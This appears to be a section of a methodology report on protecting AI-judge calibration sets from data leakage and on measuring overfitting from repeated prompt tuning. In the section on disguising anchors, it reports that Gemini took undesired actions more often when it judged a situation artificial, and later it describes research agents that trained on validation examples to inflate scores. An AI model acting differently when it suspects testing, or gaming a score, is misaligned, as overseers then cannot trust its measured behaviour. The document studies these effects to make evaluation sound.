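Researchers have exposed test data through chatbots on a large scale. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed. They exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, including more than half of the datasets almost in full. Some of the data had never been public, so OpenAI may have been the only outside organisation to hold it. In several papers, the researchers also sent labels, in some cases because they were using ChatGPT to grade outputs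 against reference answers.

The review shows what OpenAI could have trained on, which may be much more than it did train on. The total is also uncertain, because the reviewers assumed that a paper used a whole dataset unless it mentioned a sample. Researchers exposed the data by using the website, which many chose because it was free. Some kept using it after OpenAI's API policy ruled out training by default. The choice of product still matters, because people with personal Anthropic accounts can allow the company to use their chats and coding sessions to improve Claude (*How long do you store my data?*). A team should therefore keep calibration items out of personal accounts.

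### What providers keep

A promise not to train on data is different from a promise not to store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar commitment. By default, both companies still keep copies for a while. These were their general API terms in 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Logs for up to 30 days | Deletion within 30 days |
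| Batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date | Until the customer deletes them |
| Zero retention | With prior approval, for some features | By agreement, for some features |

Providers often keep data from their most convenient features the longest. OpenAI, for example, stores data from its hosted evaluation tool until the customer deletes it, and the tool is not eligible for zero data retention. A team that uploads calibration items and labels to the tool gives OpenAI both. The team can avoid this by sending the items in ordinary requests and computing agreement with the labels on its own computers.

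The 30-day limit also has exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the company to store data longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Calibration sets for safety judges may trigger a flag because they contain harmful outputs.

Retention terms can also change with a new model, which is when a team most needs to re-score its anchors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day data retention, saying it needed this to detect misuse spread over many requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private tasks. *Anthropic Drops Data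 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic partly reversed the requirement less than three months later, after business customers complained.

In November, the default retention period for Fable 5.2 was still 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get zero retention for internal business use, but only temporarily. The planned replacement for this arrangement, outlined in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. A team should check the terms for each new judge before sending it the anchors, because the team cannot recall them afterwards.

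### Local and encrypted evaluation

A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own computers doesn't have to send its calibration items to anyone. It can also keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes. But this only tests the local judge. If a commercial model grades the team's daily work, that model still has to read the items the team uses to check it.

Encrypted or isolated evaluation could let the provider keep its model secret while the team keeps its items secret. In confidential computing, the judge runs in a protected part of a processor whose memory the computer's operator cannot read. Before releasing any items, the team's software checks a signed report from the processor showing which program is running. Both sides still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Another technique, secure multiparty computation, splits the data into random-looking pieces and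 spreads them over several computers, none of which can read an item alone, but it is far slower for large models. Most teams cannot adopt either technique by themselves because the provider has to offer it.

A simpler protection is to leave some items unused. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of engineering problems, has a private reserve of 76 items that its researchers have never run on any model. If a judge later does much better on the exposed items than on the reserve, leakage may be the reason. With 200 exposed items and 76 reserved ones, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 15 points. The test works best the first time, because running the reserve through an API exposes it too.

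### Private sets run by third parties

An outside organisation can hold the items and run the judge itself, so that the judge's developers see only the results. MedPhysBench offers this service. Anyone can run its public development items, but model developers have to ask for a run on the hidden ones. If the hidden items leak, a new key generates a new set. This works because a formula supplies the correct answers, but a new calibration set would also need new human labels.

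Giving the set to a third party only changes who has to be trusted to keep it hidden. If the judge runs through an API, the third party still has to send the items to the provider. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that everyone who handles the data has to follow the rules without error.

A set's owner may also be able to read its items. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI commissioned 300 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. OpenAI could therefore see problems used to test its own models, while most other developers could not. Before relying on a third party, a team should find out who paid for the set, who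 owns it and who can read the labels.

Third parties can also leak data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, software that developers use to connect to AI models. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed labelling protocols and the criteria for selecting data. Neither report shows that calibration items leaked, but a labelling firm necessarily sees both the items and their labels.

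### Canary strings and their record

A canary string keeps a document out of training data only if developers choose to filter for it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced the method in 2022. Some later authors included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that developers who filtered only for the original would remove their documents too. The string can also reveal a failure to filter, because a model that can recite it from memory has almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

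*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Gemini 3 could reliably produce the BIG-bench canary string. Users have reported the same of Claude Opus 4.5 and, before that, of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude cases are puzzling because Anthropic's public statements suggest that it filters for canary strings.

These reports show that documents with the canary string got into training data, but those documents may not have contained any test questions, because people also quote the string when they discuss the benchmark. Google's Dave Orr has confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by canary string. It searches for the benchmark questions themselves, which can also catch copies without the string. Critics reply that this misses related material that a simple search for the string would remove, and that developers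 could easily do both.

Google's method can protect a private calibration set only if the team gives Google the questions to search for. A canary string doesn't require sharing the questions, so it is worth adding to every file that contains items or labels. The protection is weak, though. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can easily remove the string and that the original material behind a test often never contained it. The string should stay out of the text the judge receives, because it would mark the item as a test.

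### Making anchors look like ordinary work

Crowdsourcing offers a precedent for disguising test items. Companies that pay online workers to label data often mix in questions with known answers to catch careless work. If workers can recognise these questions, they can answer them carefully and rush the rest, so their results on the test questions no longer represent their ordinary work.

A judge that recognises anchors might also grade them differently. Other kinds of test suggest that recognition can change a model's behaviour in unexpected directions. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found that, in some cases, Gemini took undesired actions more often when it reasoned that a situation was artificial. The study did not test judges, so the size of any effect on grading is unknown.

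Disguising anchors takes little effort. They should be real past outputs, and the team should scatter them among the day's live requests, with the same prompt, format and account. If only the anchors go through a special zero-retention account, the account identifies them, so it is better to use that account for all the judge's work.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Hiding calibration items also makes their errors harder to notice. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and the benchmark had been in use for more than a year.

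Wrong labels limit a judge's score. Suppose 20 of 200 hidden labels are wrong, and the judge grades 95% of outputs correctly, whether the label is right or wrong. It matches 171 of the 180 correct labels and 1 of the 20 wrong ones, so the team measures 86% agreement. A perfect judge would score 90%. If the team sees only the total, it may spend weeks trying to fix a judge that is more accurate than the labels.

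An independent audit can find most of these errors with little regrading. In the example, the judge and the labels disagree on 28 items, and in 19 of them the label is wrong. An expert outside the tuning team can regrade those 28 without seeing either verdict. The auditor should also regrade a random sample of the agreements, because the judge and the label can both be wrong. An audit of procedures alone would not find such errors. For example, the academic panel described in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* reviews scoring methods and data security but not every result.

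Publishing a sample lets many more people check the items for errors. An outside reader found a faulty formula in the first public FrontierMath example, and the problem's author confirmed it in a reply to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI corrected another public problem after finding that several models had correctly answered the flawed version, according to its changelog for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For a calibration set, the sample should be random and include labels and grading guidelines. If careful reviewers find no errors in 50 such items, the error rate in the whole set is probably below about 6%.

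Published items are no longer safe for measuring a judge. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a Baidu model that answered one problem from a public coding test and then wrote out the next ones in order. Published items are still useful for comparison with hidden ones. Half the items in FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to their source documents, are public, and a model that does much better on that half than on the hidden half may have trained on it.

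The ARC Prize Foundation makes a similar comparison with a middle tier of tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which have been exposed to commercial APIs, and 120 fully private ones. The foundation requires zero-retention agreements for the semi-private tasks but accepts that these tasks may still leak slowly. It treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of leakage. The gap can also narrow because models are approaching full marks on both groups, so a narrowing gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove leakage.

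Once a team retires a set, it can publish all the items and labels. Outsiders can confirm that these are the originals if the team published a cryptographic hash when it first sealed the set. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. MedPhysBench published one for its 1,200 hidden test items. If the file includes pass-or-fail labels, the team should add a long secret random value before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone who has the items could recover the labels of a small set by trying every combination, since 20 labels have only about a million possible combinations.

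Before the release, the team should check that none of the old prompts remain in its current sets, since leaked prompts alone can help a judge.

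## How repeated tuning fits a judge to its calibration set

A calibration set can overstate how well a judge works even if nobody on the team ever sees an item or a label, because repeatedly tuning the judge to raise its score on the set is enough to cause overfitting.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Suppose a team writes 50 prompts, each of which would agree with people on 80% of new items. The team tests them all on the same 100 items and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so some prompts score above 80% by luck. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 50 is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winning prompt therefore scores about 89%, even though it would agree with people on only 80% of new items.

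Prompts for the same model usually share many mistakes, which reduces the inflation. The shared part of the error moves all 50 scores up or down together, so it gives no prompt an advantage. If the chance errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, it halves to about 4.5 points.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts. If errors are independent, testing 500 prompts instead of 50 raises it from 9 points to about 12. Using 400 calibration items instead of 100 halves the inflation.

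Choosing the highest-scoring prompt still helps when some prompts really are better. If the prompts' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner scores about 93% and has a true accuracy of about 86%, so about half of its apparent gain over the average prompt is real.

### Writing each prompt after seeing earlier results

Most teams don't write all their prompts in advance. They use the results of each test to write the next prompt.

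*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a tuning loop can accept a change that does not help: it picks the luckiest of several candidates, it runs many tests, and it bases later candidates on earlier results. Luck and repeated testing would cause errors even with new items in every round, and standard statistical corrections allow for both by counting the tests. These corrections assume that the test items were not used to create the candidate, so they fail when candidates depend on earlier results from the same items.

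Overfitting can accumulate over several edits to a judge's prompt. Suppose a judge is right on all 120 clear items in a set of 200 and on half of the 80 borderline ones, so its accuracy is 80%. The team tries eight edits to the prompt. Each edit reverses the verdicts on a different 10 borderline items and is as likely to break a correct verdict as to fix a wrong one. None of the edits would help on new items, but on this set some fix more verdicts than they break by chance. If the team combines those edits and drops the others, it gains about 10 items on average, and the score rises to 85%. Keeping only the best edit would gain about 4 items.

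Suppose a team uses a calibration set of *n* items to measure *k* averages, such as the share of a prompt's verdicts that match the labels. If the team chooses all *k* measurements in advance, the largest error grows on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier results, and those results are plain averages, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives both rates.

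For a set of 200 items, using natural logarithms, these expressions give:

| Questions | Fixed in advance, √(log k / n) | Adaptive, √(k / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Both expressions omit constant factors, so the table shows how fast the error can grow, not how large it will be. For example, the actual inflation on 200 items is about 6 points for 50 independent prompts with 80% accuracy. Doubling the error takes an increase from 10 questions to 10,000 if the questions are fixed, but only from 10 to 40 if they are adaptive.

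The difference comes from the number of prompts the team might have tested. A score on 200 items has 201 possible values, and each could have led the team to write a different second prompt. After ten scores, there are up to 201¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible next prompts. Because the team's next prompt depends on the scores, the set would have to be representative for all of these prompts to rule out a misleading result. The logarithm of the number of possible prompts grows in proportion to *k*, which is roughly why *k* replaces log *k* in the adaptive bound.

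### Random guessers that appear accurate

The standard demonstration of adaptive overfitting uses judges with no skill at all. It appears in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on safer scoring for machine-learning competitions, and has four steps:

1. Create many guessers that pass or fail each item at random.
2. Score each guesser on the set.
3. Discard every guesser that matches half of the labels or fewer.
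4. Combine the rest by majority vote on each item.

On 200 items, a random guesser gets 100 right on average, with a standard error of about 7. The guessers that survive step 3 get about 106 right, or 53%. Each survivor is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any item in the set, and a majority vote adds up these advantages. The table gives the expected accuracy.

| Random guessers | Best single guesser, same 200 items | Majority vote, same 200 items | Majority vote, new items |
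|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 61% | 50% |
| 200 | 60% | 72% | 50% |
| 800 | 61% | 88% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt ran the procedure on 12,000 random labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the scores. The combined vote scored well above chance on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000, because the scores contained no information about them. They proved that the false advantage grows on the order of √(k / n), as in the adaptive bound. The proof holds even if each score is off by up to 1/√n, which is about 7 percentage points for 200 items, so rounding scores to the nearest percentage point does not prevent the problem.

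Only the final combination of guessers depends on the scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to overfit badly. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example from ordinary statistics. An analyst has 200 samples of 50 unrelated measurements, all with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, then adds the measurements together, flipping the sign of those with negative averages. The combination has an expected sample average of 0.8 × √(50 / 200), or 0.40 standard deviations, although its true average is zero.

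*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes the same pattern as a mistake an honest but careless scientist could make. The scientist tests many weak hypotheses, none of which passes, and uses the results to build a strong one that does. A team can build a rubric in the same way by testing many criteria separately and adding each one that slightly raised agreement.

Someone who can choose the judge's verdict on each item can recover the labels exactly from its scores. Feldman and colleagues cite classical results showing that this takes on the order of n / log n scores for n pass-or-fail labels. A score on 200 items carries at most 7.7 bits of information, so recovering 200 arbitrary labels takes at least 27 scores. Prompt edits give a team much cruder control over individual verdicts, so ordinary tuning is far less efficient.

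Sets with more than two grades are harder to overfit. With *m* equally plausible grades, the worst-case error in the share of exact matches falls to about √(k / (mn)) when *k* is small compared with *n*/*m*. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gives fast procedures that reach this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. By this formula, producing the same inflation takes 2.5 times as many attempts with five grades as with two. The advantage shrinks if only two grades are plausible for most of the difficult items.

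### Two ways to guarantee valid results

Dwork and colleagues proved that a team can safely reuse a set if the answers it receives depend very little on any single item. They used differential privacy, a definition from research on protecting personal data. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, replacing an item can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. Adding random noise to each score can make the procedure differentially private.

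An overfitted prompt gets part of its score from fitting the particular items in the set. If the team learns about the set only through private answers, any prompt it writes from them is also private, however it uses the answers. The paper proves that such a prompt's score on the set is probably close to its true accuracy. This protection weakens as the team receives more answers, because their ε values add up.

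With plain averages, the number of items needed can grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions. With noisy answers, it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so *n* items support about n² questions. A third method supports nearly exponentially many questions, but its running time also grows exponentially with the number of features that describe each item. According to Feldman and colleagues, later work reduced the error with noise to about k^(1/4) / √n. For 50 questions on 200 items, this formula gives 0.19, compared with 0.50 for plain averages. Both figures again leave out constants.

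On a small calibration set, the noise added for privacy can hide most real improvements. A standard way to make one score on 200 items private at ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points, more than twice the score's ordinary standard error of 2.8 points at 80% accuracy.

Teams can also test prompts in batches. Dwork and colleagues showed that if a team asks *k* questions in *r* rounds, and chooses all the questions in a round before seeing any of that round's answers, the number of items needed grows with *r* × log *k*. Testing 50 prompts in 5 batches of 10 therefore requires far fewer items in the worst case than testing them one at a time and revising after each.

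*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the second guarantee, which relies on limiting how much the team learns from the set, measured by description length. If everything the team has learned from the set fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories, so there are at most 2^b prompts the team could test next. Suppose any prompt written in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of a badly misleading score. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the chance for the next prompt is at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in a thousand. The paper also introduces a noisy scoring method called Thresholdout and a measure called max-information, which lets a team combine this guarantee with differential privacy.

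Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from a sample of n items in the worst case. If each item has enough features, the limit holds even with unlimited computing power. In the proof, an analyst who knows the true distribution uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample, then asks a question on which that sample is unrepresentative. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) states the same limit in terms of sample size: answering Q questions requires at least on the order of √Q items. Adding simple noise to the answers is therefore close to the best an efficient method can do against a determined adversary.

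Ordinary tuning is not adversarial, and measured overfitting is often much smaller than the worst case. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested one possible explanation, that successful methods are usually simple to describe. An AI agent used scores on a validation set to design a small language model, making about 30 non-default choices. Another agent summarised the design, and new agents rebuilt the model from the summary without access to the validation set. The rebuilt models performed as well as the original when the summary was 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but much worse when it was 8. A 16-token summary can carry little information about individual validation examples, so the performance did not depend on them. When the researchers deliberately induced overfitting, the resulting gains disappeared when the model was rebuilt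 in the same way.

To check whether a judge's prompt is overfit, a team could ask someone who has not seen the calibration set to write a new prompt from a two-sentence summary of the tuned one. If the new prompt keeps most of the gain in agreement, that gain probably did not come from details of the set. If the gain disappears, the tuned prompt may be overfit or the summary may have left out something useful, and the team needs new items to find out which.

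### What each kind of result gives away

Description length also provides a way to rank the feedback a team receives. In the form given by Bertran and colleagues, the score of the next prompt is within this margin of its true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ:

margin = √((b × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

Here *b* is the number of bits the team has learned from the set. For 200 items and δ = 5%, the margin is about 10 points before any feedback. For pass-or-fail labels, the table shows how the margin widens as *b* grows.

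| Feedback from each test | Most it can reveal | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole prompt | 1 bit | 16 points after 10 tests |
| Score | 7.7 bits | 38 points after 10 tests |
| List of the judge's errors | 200 bits | 60 points after 1 test |
| The labelled items themselves | All the text and labels | No useful limit |

These are worst-case margins, and the inflation from ordinary tuning is usually much smaller.

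A pass-or-fail result often reveals much less than one bit. Nakkiran and Błasiok considered an analyst who tests up to *s* hypotheses and stops after *k* of them pass. If each false hypothesis has a probability of at most *p* of passing, the chance of accepting any false one is at most s^k × p. For a team that stops at the first pass, *k* = 1. If it tests 50 prompts and a useless prompt passes 0.1% of the time, the chance of a false pass is at most 5%, the same limit as for 50 prompts written in advance. Until the first pass, the team can only have seen fails, so it cannot use the results to find a prompt that suits the set.

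A score also shows how close each prompt came, which the random-guesser procedure uses. Coarser rounding helps only a little, because reporting scores to the nearest 5 points still leaves 21 possible values, or 4.4 bits.

An error list is far more revealing, because a team that knows the judge's verdicts can use it to work out every pass-or-fail label. The correct label is the opposite of the judge's verdict for each listed item and the same as the verdict for the rest. The team can then write a rule for each mistake. Access to the items makes this even easier, because the team can copy their wording into the prompt and often guess a label before running any test.

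### Inflated baselines

If a team tunes a judge on its anchors, the judge's recorded scores start too high, and a later fall may only be that inflation disappearing. In the example of the 50 prompts, the winning prompt scored 89% on 100 items but was right on only 80% of new ones. If those 100 items are also the team's anchors, the inflation stays hidden as long as the judge doesn't change, because it keeps giving the same verdicts on them.

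The inflation can disappear when the provider replaces the model. If the chance errors of the old and new versions have a correlation of *r*, the expected new score is

new anchor score = new true accuracy + r × old inflation

The inflation here is 9 points.

| True accuracy, old → new | Correlation *r* | Anchor score, old → new | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 80% | 0 | 89% → 80% | −9 points |
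| 80% → 80% | 0.5 | 89% → 84.5% | −4.5 points |
| 80% → 75.5% | 1 | 89% → 84.5% | −4.5 points |
| 80% → 83% | 0.5 | 89% → 87.5% | −1.5 points |

Anchor scores fall by the same amount in the two middle rows, but only one of those judges has become less accurate. In the last row, the new judge is more accurate but scores lower on the anchors. In each case, a difference in verdicts correctly shows that the judge has changed, but the anchor scores give the wrong size or direction for the change in accuracy.

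A significance test does not solve this, because it assumes the team chose the prompt without using the anchors. In the first row, an ordinary paired test at the 5% level would show a significant decline more than a third of the time, even though true accuracy is unchanged.

The earlier check on unused archived outputs can also measure this inflation. If the judge gets 89% on the anchors and 80% on 200 equally difficult unused outputs, the estimated inflation is 9 points, with a standard error of about 5 if both scores are treated as independent samples. Scoring the new version of the judge on the same unused outputs then gives a fair comparison with the old one. The team has to collect the old judge's verdicts on those outputs before the provider withdraws the model.

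## How much overfitting has been measured

The worst-case bounds show how far repeated tuning could inflate a judge's score. To find out how far it does so in practice, researchers compare the gain on the items they used for tuning with the gain on held-out items, which they kept out of the process:

overfitting = gain on tuning items − gain on held-out items

Each gain is the tuned prompt's score minus the original prompt's score on the same items. If the held-out items are harder, both prompts score lower on them, so most of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Comparing only the tuned prompt's scores on the tuning and held-out items would make harder held-out items look like overfitting.

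Few studies have tested AI judges for overfitting, and most of those used small sets. More evidence comes from prompts for other tasks and from machine-learning benchmarks.

### Judges tested on held-out items

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, used AI judges to score how faithfully AI-written texts reported a set of supplied facts. They labelled 540 texts on a scale from 1 to 5, then repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores closer to those labels. After finalizing the prompt, they labelled another 108 texts, chosen by the same method, and scored both sets with DeepSeek and four other judges that had not been used in the tuning.

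The table shows exact agreement and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Each cell gives the result on the 540 tuning texts, then on the 108 held-out texts.

| Judge | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 → 0.350 | 54.8% → 48.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 → 0.711 | 65.7% → 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 → 0.755 | 67.6% → 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 → 0.739 | 66.7% → 69.4% |
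| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 → 0.750 | 65.4% → 71.3% |

DeepSeek's exact agreement fell by 7 points on the held-out texts, while the other four judges' rose by 3 to 6 points. Overfitting is the most likely explanation, since harder texts should have lowered the other judges' agreement too. The size of the overfitting is uncertain. DeepSeek's 7-point drop has a standard error of about 5, so that drop alone could be chance, but its decline of 9 to 13 points relative to the other judges is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also used DeepSeek's early scores to select a varied mix of texts, which may have affected its agreement differently from the other judges'.

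*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows that a very small development set can miss differences between versions of a judge. The judge was a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. An automated optimiser rewrote the agents' prompts using 24 development items. Two of the resulting versions tied on those items but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out items.

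| Version | Correct out of 24 | Correct out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Optimised, starting with the sceptical agent | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| Optimised, starting with the domain expert | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

The domain-expert version fell by 16 points between the two sets, but overfitting explains less than half of this. The original prompts fell by 9 points without any tuning, so the held-out items were probably harder. By the formula above, overfitting was 4.2 − (−2.5), or 6.7 points. Even that could be due to chance, because the whole gain on the development set came from one item.

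The sceptic-first version was right on every held-out item that the other optimised version got right, plus ten more. Its lead over the original prompts is less certain. It fixed seven of their errors and added none, but repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about four items, and the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the seven alternatives tested.

Noise can also look like progress when a judge is being revised. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and an AI agent revised a judge's prompt about 50 times, and kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa for the same prompt could change by about 0.13 between runs, so a team that kept the highest score could record much of that gain without improving the judge. The researchers guarded against this by ignoring small changes, testing revisions on additional items and rejecting edits that gave the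 right score for the wrong reason.

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a judging task based on HelpSteer2, the prompt chosen as the best of several rewrites did worse than the starting prompt. Overfitting may not be the cause, because the method discards the starting prompt and so has to return a rewrite even if all of them are bad.

### Prompts for other tasks

Optimising a judge's prompt is much like optimising any other prompt, so studies of other tasks give a rough guide to how much of a gain disappears on new items. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds. The tasks covered law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy, and most validation sets had 25 to 32 items. GPT-5 received the results on the validation items, and most runs also used those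 results to choose the final prompt.

In the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. The gap was small on general-knowledge questions (2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on test) and larger on the other tasks (15.0 and 8.9).

Total accuracy often changed little even when many individual answers changed. When GPT-4o-mini classified legal statements as hearsay or not hearsay, the new prompt raised validation accuracy by 12 percentage points, or three of 25 items. On the 49 test items, it corrected eight answers and made nine correct ones wrong.

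Showing the optimiser the test items had a much larger effect. In a separate check by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the feedback included test examples and 73.4% when it didn't.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test set. The agent searched a fixed collection of documents and wrote reports with citations. AI judges helped score each report from 0 to 1, based on whether it answered the question and whether its sources supported its claims. An optimiser learned from 24 training tasks and chose between prompts using 24 validation tasks. The researchers then tested the chosen prompt on 500 tasks. The training, validation and test tasks had no topics in common.

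| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The test gain was real in every run, but on average it was only half as large as the validation gain.

Memorised answers were probably not the cause, even though training questions with their answers and sources made up nearly half of the best prompt from the first run. That prompt gained only 0.090 on those same training questions, about as much as on the test set. Memorised answers were also unlikely to help on the validation tasks, which covered different topics.

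Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to choosing prompts based on a few noisy scores. The test results support this: gains on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The first run's gap of 0.123 is about two standard errors, and picking the best of seven prompts makes a gap of that size more likely.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied how much the optimiser learned about each report's faults. When it received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, the prompts' scores on 120 held-out tasks rose by an average of 0.075. When it received only a single overall score, held-out scores fell by 0.021, even though validation scores had risen by 0.040. Each figure averages just two runs, but the results suggest that hiding detail can also stop an optimiser from finding changes that work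 elsewhere. A team can give detailed feedback on the tuning set without revealing anything about the items reserved for the final check.

### Large benchmarks show much less overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years without the severe overfitting that the worst-case theory allows. In a 2019 study described by Bertran and colleagues, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. This suggests that scores fell because the new images were harder. If repeated tuning had caused the drop, much of the improvement on the old tests should have disappeared on the new ones.

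Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contestants could use a public leaderboard to adjust their models, but a separate test set determined the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues reached a similar result with AI research agents. Each agent repeatedly changed a model's training code, in some cases for several hundred rounds, and saw only the resulting validation score. The eight datasets included images, census records, text and human preferences, and most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Validation scores stayed close to scores on a hidden test set throughout. The task most like tuning a judge was training a reward model, which used 5,000 validation examples.

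Most of the agents' methods also passed the compression test described earlier. The researchers selected 41 points at which an agent had improved its score, then had new agents rebuild each model from a summary of at most 32 tokens. In 38 cases, the rebuilt model's validation result was within 5% of the original's or better. Agents given no summary did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries helped.

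The 5% allowance makes this a coarse test. For a model with 94% accuracy, it permits a loss of almost 5 points, which is larger than many of the gains judge teams look for.

The agents did overfit when the researchers encouraged them to. The researchers let the agents read the validation examples and labels, and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks, the researchers also reduced the validation set to as few as 200 examples or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the hidden test set.

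The agents did this by training their models on the validation examples. Rebuilding the models from 128-token summaries identified all 38 cases but also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. The researchers changed the instructions, the access and some of the datasets together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

### Why these results may not apply to judge sets

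One explanation for the limited overfitting on large benchmarks, proposed by Mania and colleagues in 2019, is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. As in the earlier example of prompts with correlated errors, shared mistakes reduce how much picking the best model inflates its score.

Different judge prompts also lead to some of the same mistakes. In Ji's study, 49 of the 120 held-out items were judged wrongly under the original prompts and all seven alternatives. But the overlap varies with the task and model. Mitra and Mahmud found that optimisation changed whether the answer was correct on 6% to 35% of test items.

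Even when prompts are similar, chance affects their scores much more on a small set than on a large one. Suppose a team tests 50 equally accurate prompts, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of items.

| Items in the set | Standard error of the difference between two prompts | Average inflation of the best prompt's score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.9 points | 13 points |
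| 200 | 2.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

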